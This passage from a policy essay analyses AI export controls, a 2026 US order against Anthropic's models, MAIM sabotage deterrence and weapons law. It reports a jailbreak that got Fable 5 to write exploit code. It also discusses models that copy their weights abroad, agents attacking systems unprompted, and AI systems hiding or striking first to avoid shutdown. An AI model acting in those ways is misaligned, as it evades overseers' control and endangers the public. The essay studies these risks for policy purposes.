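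The first chip rules, in October 2022, kept the best AI chips and some of the machines that make them from China and certain other destinations. In 2023 the bureau adjusted the technical limits and extended the rules to more countries. It also began requiring a licence for sales to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate.

The January 2025 rule, issued in the Biden administration's last week, was far more ambitious. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* outlines these tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, while countries under arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most countries fell in between, and each was capped at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia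 H100 chips over about three years, unless a buyer earned special status by meeting security standards.

The same rule created entry 4E091, the first control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations (Hogan Lovells, 2025). A company would have needed a licence and strict security to store such weights abroad.

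This control never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Holland & Knight (2026) found that the promised replacement had not appeared by June 2026. The weights entry therefore remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

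Meanwhile the administration loosened the chip rules for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H100, with 25% going to the US government (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Since January 2026 officials have reviewed these sales case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and requires an independent US laboratory to test the product. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

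The shipping rules left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials think dealers are more likely to pass them on, though there is an exception for many American-owned buyers.

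"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the working speed used earlier for MIRI's treaty, a cluster that size would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule does not affect small customers and is aimed at companies that want to train large models.

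Chip controls depend on tracing the chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have ended up in China. If so, a very large quantity got past the industry's best-protected chokepoint. Having to smuggle chips would still make them more expensive and slower to get, which helps a government that wants a few years' lead but is much less useful for ruling out a dangerous system.

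### Eighteen days in June

One revealing test of export control concerned access to finished models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, the White House had planned a 90-day review, cut it to 30 days after industry leaders objected, and ruled out mandatory licensing in the final text.

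A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

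Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised concerns with the White House. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export or transfer two of its models, including to any foreign person anywhere. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

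David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export law as a last resort when the company refused.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read and repair some code. When the company later ran the same tests on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. The R Street Institute also notes that the technique worked on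 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government took no action against.

The government's wider worry was more reasonable than its evidence. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If a small bypass had been the first step towards a large one, waiting for proof could have been dangerous. But nobody had found a general bypass, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some narrow ones. A rule that withdrew a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass would keep every advanced model off the market.

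Security specialists also thought the order would weaken defence. One researcher who had read the findings told reporters that Amazon's team had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. According to the R Street Institute, she called the shutdown "an own goal". Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and lost access overnight along with everyone else. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it baffling that the US would loosen restrictions on chip sales to China while cutting off American allies.

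The government began to reverse itself after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain "trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not mention Fable 5. DW reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff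 and computing power for joint research.

Supporters of export control can fairly call this a qualified success. Within an evening, a regulator with no special AI law stopped a product used around the world, and within three weeks it got better safeguards and closer cooperation. The same episode worries critics because the government published no criteria beforehand, did not set out its evidence in the letter, and targeted a firm that was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

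### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The letter's legal basis depends on what crosses the border when someone abroad queries an American model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a catch-all for items that may reach military-intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless required a licence for every foreign person, including civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for that.

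Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control. One is the model's weights, which fit most easily into export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

A model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working attack code could meet that definition. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items those answers would help someone make. Most of the answers did not yet exist, and the bureau has said that potential access alone does not release technology.

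Access to the running model is the hardest case, and it was the one that mattered to customers. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough. A person who chats with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and that those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked it.

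The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. If enough questions can extract much of a model's ability, selling access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to software, which comes as source code that people can read and object code that machines run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.

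The analogy is a strong argument about what the current rules mean but a weaker one about what they should be. Reconstructing source code takes experts a long time, whereas distillation can be as cheap as the $10,000 exercise mentioned earlier. For that reason, a legislature could sensibly require a licence for access to the most capable models. It would then have to decide which models and customers to cover and find a way to check who the customers are.

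Sanctions law offers another route, since the Treasury already bans providing some cloud services to Russia. However, the emergency powers behind those sanctions do not cover "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, raised this point among others when it sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

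The November chip rule attaches the licence to the chips and treats a data centre's later decision to serve a large Chinese customer as a change in how those chips are used. Officials therefore do not have to argue that renting out a computer counts as exporting it. The same rule finally deleted the American control list's separate entry for model weights, which are the most valuable file an AI company owns.

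### China draws the line at transfer

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Officials spoke of preventing "misuse and abuse", according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026).

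China's draft controls would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad. They would not cover foreigners who use a model hosted in China through an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. Some exporters have had to register transfers in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

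| Measure | Chips | Model weights | Use of a model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025, never enforced | Licence worldwide, with exceptions for allies | Licence for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026, withdrawn after 18 days | Not covered | Licence for two named models | Licence for every foreign user |
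| US rule, November 2026, in force | Licence by destination, customer and use, including large-scale rental to Chinese companies | Entry deleted | Not covered |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Some chip design technology | Overseas deployment of restricted models | Excluded |

The Chinese approach is easier to administer because ministries can question a company that wants to build a data centre in Jakarta, but would struggle to judge millions of conversations. The approach also lets Chinese firms keep selling AI services abroad. The drawback is that a foreigner who wants to misuse a restricted model can do so through the permitted connection, unless the developer's safeguards prevent it.

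### Encryption and published weights

The United States has tried before to keep copyable software at home. Until 1996 its export rules classed most strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, as a munition. In the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market products only if the key was no longer than 40 bits. American customers could buy 128-bit products, and each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using spare time on more than a hundred workstations.

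Strong encryption was already available abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies quickly spread over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years, then dropped the case. The controls did not apply to printed books, so his supporters printed the program's source code, took the pages to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. In 1999 an appeals court panel found that source code was protected speech, though the full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

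The export controls had some effect, since large American companies obeyed them and many foreign customers made do with weak encryption for most of a decade. But they also created a security flaw that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This put Americans at risk as well as the foreigners whose encryption the rules were meant to weaken.

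Closed model weights should be easier to control than encryption was. A foreign mathematician could write a strong encryption program from published papers, but nobody can produce the weights of a leading model without enormous computation. Companies also guard their weights as trade secrets. Once weights leak, though, they become as hard to control as encryption was.

Open-weight models are already largely outside American export controls, as encryption eventually was. The rules generally do not cover published technology, and the January 2025 rule left out open weights. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open ones, because requiring a licence for them would achieve nothing when a better model was free to download. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a better open one. The US government cannot prevent this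 by licensing American firms, because Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers also publish weights.

Anthropic's tests in June suggest how quickly this limit can matter. If an openly available model can reproduce the exploit that prompted an emergency order, the order delays only users who prefer Fable 5. Export control can still protect the lead that the best closed models have over the best open ones, but that lead is a matter of months or perhaps a year or two. Supporters who want more than that need limits on publication, which would have to come from domestic law and would revive the free-speech fight over encryption.

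### A licence binds an exporter

Export law depends on someone deciding to send an item abroad. The American regulations define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item out of the country. Chip dealers and AI companies fit this definition. But when a model misbehaves inside its developer's own data centre, that involves no export, so there is nothing to license. A company can train a system there, let it run much of the company's research for months and watch it acquire privileges that nobody granted it, all without needing an export licence.

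The June letter is consistent with this, even though it led Anthropic to take a model down inside the United States. Lutnick's order applied only to foreign persons. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept both models running for American customers and staff. An order meant to stop a dangerous system would apply no matter who was using it. Rozenshtein points out that a control on foreign employees could even lock out some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

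Deemed-export rules give officials some leverage over domestic AI laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers. A government could threaten to bar those researchers from working on a model until the developer made it safer. This would regulate safety only indirectly, and a developer with enough American staff could continue without the foreign researchers.

Suppose a model running in Virginia copies itself to a rented server in Frankfurt, as a model did between servers in a laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe. If it has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file is a terabyte and would take a little over two hours to send on a one-gigabit connection. The regulations treat any transmission out of the country as an export. But the model is not a legal person, its developer did not decide to send the file, and the German company that rents out the server may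 not know what it received.

American officials would probably pursue the developer. Civil penalties under export law do not require proof of intent, but criminal penalties require a wilful violation. A developer that had seen the model attempt this in testing would be in a weaker position, because "knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. The prospect of a fine might persuade companies to guard their outgoing connections more carefully, but it would not retrieve the copy. Because the weights entry was removed from the control list in November, sending the file to Germany might not even have needed a licence.

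Agents that attack outside systems without orders, as several did in 2026, pose a smaller version of the problem. An agent that sends attack code to a foreign server may be exporting a controlled tool, but no employee chose the tool or the destination.

Chip controls would help a little after an escape, because a copied model needs somewhere to run and would find fewer advanced chips in poorly supervised data centres. However, the limits in the November rule suit companies that train models, and running a model takes far fewer chips. The terabyte of weights above would fit on about 16 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, with some room for the model's working memory. More than forty copies could run within the rule's limit of about 760 chips. The limit also applies only to customers with headquarters in China or another listed place, so a model that rented computers through an American shell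 company would not trigger it.

Licence conditions come closest to dealing with the AI system itself. Under the January 2025 rule, companies could have stored the most advanced model weights abroad only with strict security. Limits on what can leave a server and who can approve a transfer hinder a model trying to copy itself as well as a thief trying to steal it. Officials could also require companies to monitor the model's actions or report its attempts to escape. But these conditions would apply only to copies that a company wanted to send abroad. Developers usually keep their newest and least-tested models at home, where they can run them without an export licence.

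## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Export licences do not cover a model that its developer builds and runs at home, but a foreign government might be able to disable it by hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on that possibility in a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The strategy's second pillar includes export controls, but most of the debate since has been about sabotage.

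### Spies, warnings and sabotage

A state that follows MAIM first uses espionage to learn which of a rival's AI projects could upset the balance of power. It leaves alone data centres that only run consumer chatbots. The proposal's supporters worry most about an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or the developers could lose control of the resulting systems.

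The state then warns its rival about what it will not tolerate. If the rival continues the work, the state escalates in steps. It starts with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025), one of the most systematic critiques, grants that escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker show that it is serious.

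Suppose Chinese analysts learn that an American company is about to have ten thousand copies of one model do its research. Beijing might first send a private warning through diplomats. If that failed, its hackers could corrupt the training data so that the next model performed worse than expected. Later they could shut down a data centre's cooling, which the Americans would notice.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make this standoff more stable by building data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer civilians, and by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that states need not rely on spies alone. They deny advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, written by people who did not want a nuclear war.

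### Why its authors call it the default

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty, because governments already have both the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. A rival that built superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Developers train leading models on hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks as a matter of routine.

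There is little evidence that governments think this way. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, says only that such a standoff may soon begin. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, Mazarr sees no sign of one yet. He writes that American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay there, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research and policy agenda, lists the lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap. If Washington adopted such a strategy, it would weaken MAIM, because it would aim to deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on as a threat.

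### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, gives a formula for this. If we leave out the cost of the attack itself, a first strike pays only when

V > D × (1 − π) / π

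where V is the value of the prize, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. If π is 1%, the prize has to be worth 99 times the damage. No sane leader would see such a prize in a nuclear war, so both sides wait.

A state that completes and controls a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other state, and so may have no retaliation to fear. Under MAIM, a rival therefore has to act before the project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that it reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy.

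Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics should not judge MAIM by tests designed for nuclear weapons. A state that expects sabotage to make its project fail has less reason to start, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to make the other side regret an act even if it succeeds. Denial is usually steadier, but it works only if failure is very likely.

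### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how likely. Suppose a government values restraint at 30 points, because restraint preserves its present security. A successful bid for superintelligence is worth 100 points, and a bid that ends in sabotage costs 20 points in wasted money and damage. The rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and, if it notices, an 80% chance of disabling it. The overall chance of sabotage is therefore 72%, and the bid is worth

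0.28 × 100 − 0.72 × 20 = 13.6

This is less than 30, so the government holds back. It would do so at any chance of sabotage above about 58%.

If its leaders instead believe that the winner will dominate the world permanently, and they value success at 1,000, the bid is worth about 266. The chance of sabotage would then have to exceed 95% to deter them. Better spying by the rival would not be enough, because even a rival certain to notice the project would fail to disable it one time in five.

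Concealment has a similar effect. If the prize is worth only 100 but the government hides the project so well that the rival has a 30% chance of noticing, the chance of sabotage falls to 24% and the bid is worth about 71.

| Case | Value of success | Loss if sabotaged | Chance of sabotage | Value of the bid | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited prize, visible project | 100 | 20 | 72% | 13.6 | Restraint (30) |
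| Permanent prize, visible project | 1,000 | 20 | 72% | 265.6 | Bid |
| Limited prize, hidden project | 100 | 20 | 24% | 71.2 | Bid |
| Permanent prize, visible project, wider attacks | 1,000 | 350 | 72% | 28 | Restraint (30) |

The last row illustrates one of Abecassis's arguments, that when the prize looks permanent, the rival can restore deterrence only by threatening far more than the project itself, such as power grids or military bases. This shifts the strategy from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

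The value of restraint can also change. A government that suspects its rival of racing in secret might value restraint at less than zero, and then even the 13.6-point bid in the first row looks attractive. The threat therefore has to be mutual, so that each side has some confidence that the other's project would also fail.

Fear of losing control of the technology, by contrast, makes leaders easier to deter. Suppose the leaders who value permanent dominance at 1,000 also think a finished system has a 45% chance of escaping their control, and they count that disaster as a loss of 1,000. A finished project is then worth only 100 on average, so restraint is again the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which a moratorium on superintelligence can, under certain conditions, serve a state's own interest. Governments that dismiss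 the risk are harder to deter and also more likely to lose control.

### Visibility and red lines

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, treats a regime like MAIM as one possible future and says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could see enough, because spies can watch chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 for roughly this reason. A false alarm would be just as dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack.

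Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan to obtain them by threat is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and under MAIM it would need the inspections to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it does not fully answer Arnold, because a government that has already declared sabotage legitimate will more readily act on a false alarm.

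It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Even an intelligence recursion does not provide a clear line, because developers approach it gradually as their models take over more of the research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages may already be under way, since AI agents that write code have become crucial to building AI.

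Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work even when the red lines are vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack that does enough damage to critical infrastructure, without specifying how much is enough, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is helpful but too favorable to their argument, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while the share of a company's research that its models do is hard to measure even from inside the company.

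The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Abecassis says a recursion could move too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Abecassis would set the red line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would make MAIM similar to the MIRI treaty described earlier, but enforced by sabotage, and it would delay many of AI's benefits.

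### Dispersed data centres and the risk of war

Even a state that knew exactly what to attack might not be able to stop a rival's AI project. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert attacks have a mixed record. According to the figure Abecassis uses, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed the projects without ever stopping them.

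Delay matters because a state can try again. In the worked example, each attempt had a 28% chance of success. If the state made three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect the problem to grow as better algorithms and methods for training across many sites eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They therefore think deterrence can slow AI but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope MAIM will work for some years, until states agree on something easier to verify. They add that hiding and hardening data centres takes money and time, which slows the project even if nobody attacks it.

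Better defences also make the threat more dangerous to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI companies close off cyberattacks and catch infiltrators, a rival has little left to threaten except missile strikes. Even a cyberattack may provoke a severe response. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case the United States would have deterred it from sabotage.

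Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but they think it might if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. The threat is therefore most believable when the least time remains to carry it out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that adversaries who feared a decisive American advantage might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this supports them, since the danger comes from the race and MAIM gives states a way to signal before they attack. Critics of MAIM can instead conclude that governments should avoid turning this fear into a doctrine.

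Two more recent proposals from RAND follow that advice. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI, while each prepares its infrastructure and society to withstand shocks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI. These plans are hard to combine with MAIM, which works only if AI facilities stay exposed, because Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them. His plan would reduce the temptation to attack but also leave other countries with less power to stop a reckless project.

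### Governments and runaway systems

MAIM's power to stop a reckless project is the strongest reason to consider it as a safeguard against loss of control. A government planning an intelligence recursion has territory, a budget and leaders who want to stay in office, so its rivals have something to threaten. The rivals need to see the project and believe that it might go wrong, but like treaty inspectors, they do not need to know what goals the finished system would have.

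Once an AI system is acting on its own, there may be nobody to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the strategy, seem to recognise this. In their summary of risks, they assign loss of control during a recursion to deterrence, but they assign AI agents already loose in the world to nonproliferation, the pillar that includes export controls. They describe how such an agent might copy itself from one data centre to another. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state would punish if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacked it.

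Sabotage could still stop a system by force, even if the system doesn't respond to threats. But like the strikes allowed in MIRI's draft treaty, it would not reach copies running elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on, so they think the only chance to stop it would come earlier.

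The threat of sabotage could also make it harder to deal with an AI system that escapes. A government that lost control of a system might need other countries to search their data centres for copies. But admitting the loss could provoke the attack that its rivals had threatened, so officials would have a reason to keep quiet while the copies spread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states that deter one another may want AI systems that are good at prevailing over powerful adversaries, and that training for this may encourage power-seeking. They leave the overall effect open, because deterrence would also give safety research more time.

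It is less clear whether people could deter the AI system itself. Abecassis lists several conditions for deterrence, including that the target responds to potential gains and losses. A system with goals might meet this condition, since being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. But it might respond by hiding, copying itself or striking first. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI system will gain the upper hand and the system expects them to shut it down, so each has a reason to act first even if both would rather cooperate. A government can promise a rival government that it will be safe if it holds back, but it is hard to see what it could promise an AI system that it intends to switch off.

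## The case that weapons law and state responsibility already apply

International law places duties on the governments and people who build, buy and use machines, rather than trying to deter or bargain with the machines themselves. Some lawyers think these duties are enough. When an AI-controlled weapon kills the wrong people, they would ask which state fielded it and what rule that state broke, as they would for a stray missile. Governments broadly accept this starting point, and the UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that existing international law applies to such weapons.

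### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing, buying or adopting a new weapon to decide whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews, usually through military lawyers who work with engineers, and no international body checks the results. The United States never joined the 1977 protocol that contains Article 36, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.

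A reviewer first checks the treaties that ban particular weapons, then international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law forbids weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, that nobody can aim at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit. Whether a shell complies depends mostly on its fragments, blast and average miss distance. The reviewer can leave the choice of target to the soldier who fires it. In an autonomous weapon, software makes part of that choice, so the reviewer has to test the software as well.

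Reviewing a weapon under Article 36 is difficult because the share of its targets that are civilian depends on where an army uses it, and the article sets no minimum accuracy. Suppose a drone's software correctly flags 99% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian lorries. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 99% of its targets will be tanks. On a main road with fifty lorries for every tank, about a third of its targets will be lorries, even with the same software. A reviewer therefore has to approve a weapon together with the places and conditions in which an army may use it.

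Modern software can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, cites an experiment in which a program trained to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow in the background. A weapon with a similar flaw might pass its tests and then fail when the season changed.

If a weapon makes no wrong attacks in 300 independent trials, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1%. But if engineers later retrain the software, those trials describe a version that the army no longer uses. The army can repeat the trials after every update, although this is expensive. If the weapon keeps learning during a mission, no one can test each change before the weapon attacks.

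The Pentagon has tried to address this in its directive on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version, which Boutin quotes, defined autonomous weapons as those that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The January 2023 revision requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Testers must evaluate a system again if machine learning changes how it operates. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request operator input.

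The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. It also doesn't cover software for cyber operations, the kind of military system that most resembles the AI agents discussed so far.

### The draft rules on autonomous weapons

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on common rules in Geneva since 2017. The group decides by consensus and meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The elements are not binding, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

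The group did at least agree on a definition, after years of failing to. The definition, given in legal scholar Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and technical components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the chair explained that the wording concerns what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the group of targets themselves. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to attack, the definition applies. It seems to cover the radar-hunting Harpy drone mentioned earlier.

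Sari thinks the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. In a modern military network, sensors and programs can change roles from hour to hour, so a component might count as part of a weapon just because it could send data to one. States might then have to review it under Article 36. On that reading, an army that used a commercial AI model to sort drone footage might have to review the model, even though the developer also sells it to insurance companies.

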